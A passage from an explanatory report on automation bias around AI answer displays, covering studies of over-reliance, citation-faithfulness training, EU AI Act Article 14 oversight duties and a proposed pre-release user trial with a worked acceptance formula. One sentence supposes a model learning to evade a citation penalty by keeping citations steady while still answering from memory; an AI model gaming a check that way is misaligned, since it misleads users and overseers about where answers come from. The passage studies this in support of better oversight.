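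Two studies give more direct evidence that people's preferences are a poor guide for designers. In Buçinca and colleagues' study, people who trusted the AI more, or liked using it more, tended to do worse when it was wrong. Ghosh and colleagues found that people considered the what-if questions more helpful, although the questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance more. A company that chooses displays by satisfaction surveys could easily choose the less protective display.

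Rewarding models for better citations has not yet been shown to make those citations more faithful. After training, Chuang and colleagues measured only whether the cited sources supported the claims. Khan and Bhuyan proposed a penalty for citations that follow planted words but have not tested it. A model could learn to avoid that penalty by keeping its citations steady while still answering from memory.

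Rewarding a model for changing its answer when the source changes would target faithfulness more directly, but it would also teach the model to repeat mistakes in its sources, like the false release year for the iPhone. Rewarding the model for reporting conflicts between its source and its memory might avoid this, and would give the reader something to check.

### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

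Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely automatically or too much on a system's output. They must also be able to interpret the output correctly and to disregard or override it.

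These duties do not apply yet. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that a new regulation postponed the main deadline for high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, without changing the duties on human oversight. Some other high-risk systems have until August 2028. *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025, updated October 2026) also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Raposo, who considers the rules for high-risk systems excessive, calls the changes more cosmetic than real.

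Article 14 sets no limit on how often people may accept wrong answers and prescribes no test. A provider might try to satisfy the part on automation bias with a notice or a training session, but the experiments on warnings suggest that this alone would change little. Measuring how often overseers reject wrong outputs would give the provider much better evidence that they can oversee the system. Many everyday uses of chatbots and search tools fall outside the high-risk categories, so buyers of those products can't rely on Article 14.

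### An acceptance test before release

A company can test a display before release in five steps:

1. Write down what the display is supposed to show, such as where an answer came from, whether a source supports it, or how likely it is to be right.
2. Audit that property on a random sample of real answers. For support, read the sources. For causal influence, alter the sources or cover the highlighted areas.
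3. Grade the same answers as right or wrong, and calculate how often the display appears with each.
4. Randomly assign people who resemble the real users to see no display, the real display or an inert version. Give every group both right and wrong answers, and realistic time limits.
5. Record how many right and wrong answers each group accepts, how long they take and how often they open a source. Trust and satisfaction are worth recording too, but they shouldn't decide the result.

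The participants should include people who like AI. Scientific American reports an experiment in which people received guidance that was right only half the time. Among those who believed it came from AI, people with more positive attitudes towards AI did worse.

Before the trial, the company should decide how large a rise in accepted wrong answers it would tolerate. Let p be the AI's accuracy, g the expected rise in the share of right answers that people accept, and k the harm from accepting a wrong answer divided by the harm from rejecting a right one. The gain and the harm balance when the rise in the share of wrong answers accepted is

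(p × g) / ((1 − p) × k)

If the AI is right 90% of the time, the display should raise acceptance of right answers by 5 points, and accepting a wrong answer is ten times as harmful, the limit is

(0.90 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 10) = 4.5 points

If the company treated both mistakes as equally harmful, the limit would be 45 points, and almost any display would pass. The choice of k therefore largely determines whether a display passes, and the people those errors would harm should have a say in it.

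The display should not ship if the 95% interval for the rise in accepted wrong answers extends above the limit. If the limit is 4.5 points, a display with a measured rise of 1 point and an interval from −2 to 4 would pass. A display with the same rise and an interval from −6 to 8 would not, because the trial was too small to rule out serious harm. If people accept about 40% of wrong answers without the display and the display has no real effect, the trial needs roughly 1,900 independent decisions about wrong answers in each group to have an 80% chance of passing. It needs more if each person makes several decisions.

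If the trial shows that people accept fewer right answers than expected, the company should recalculate the limit with the actual gain. The company should not ship a display that leads people to accept more wrong answers but no more right ones. If the inert version has the same effect as the real one, people are probably responding to the display's appearance, and the company should redesign it even if it meets the limit.

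Most buyers can't run a trial of this size, but they can ask the seller how often people accepted wrong answers with and without the display. They should also ask which version of the model the seller tested. After an update, the same green underline or numbered citation may appear beside wrong answers more often. The seller therefore has to repeat the audit for each new version, and repeat the user trial if the audit results change much.
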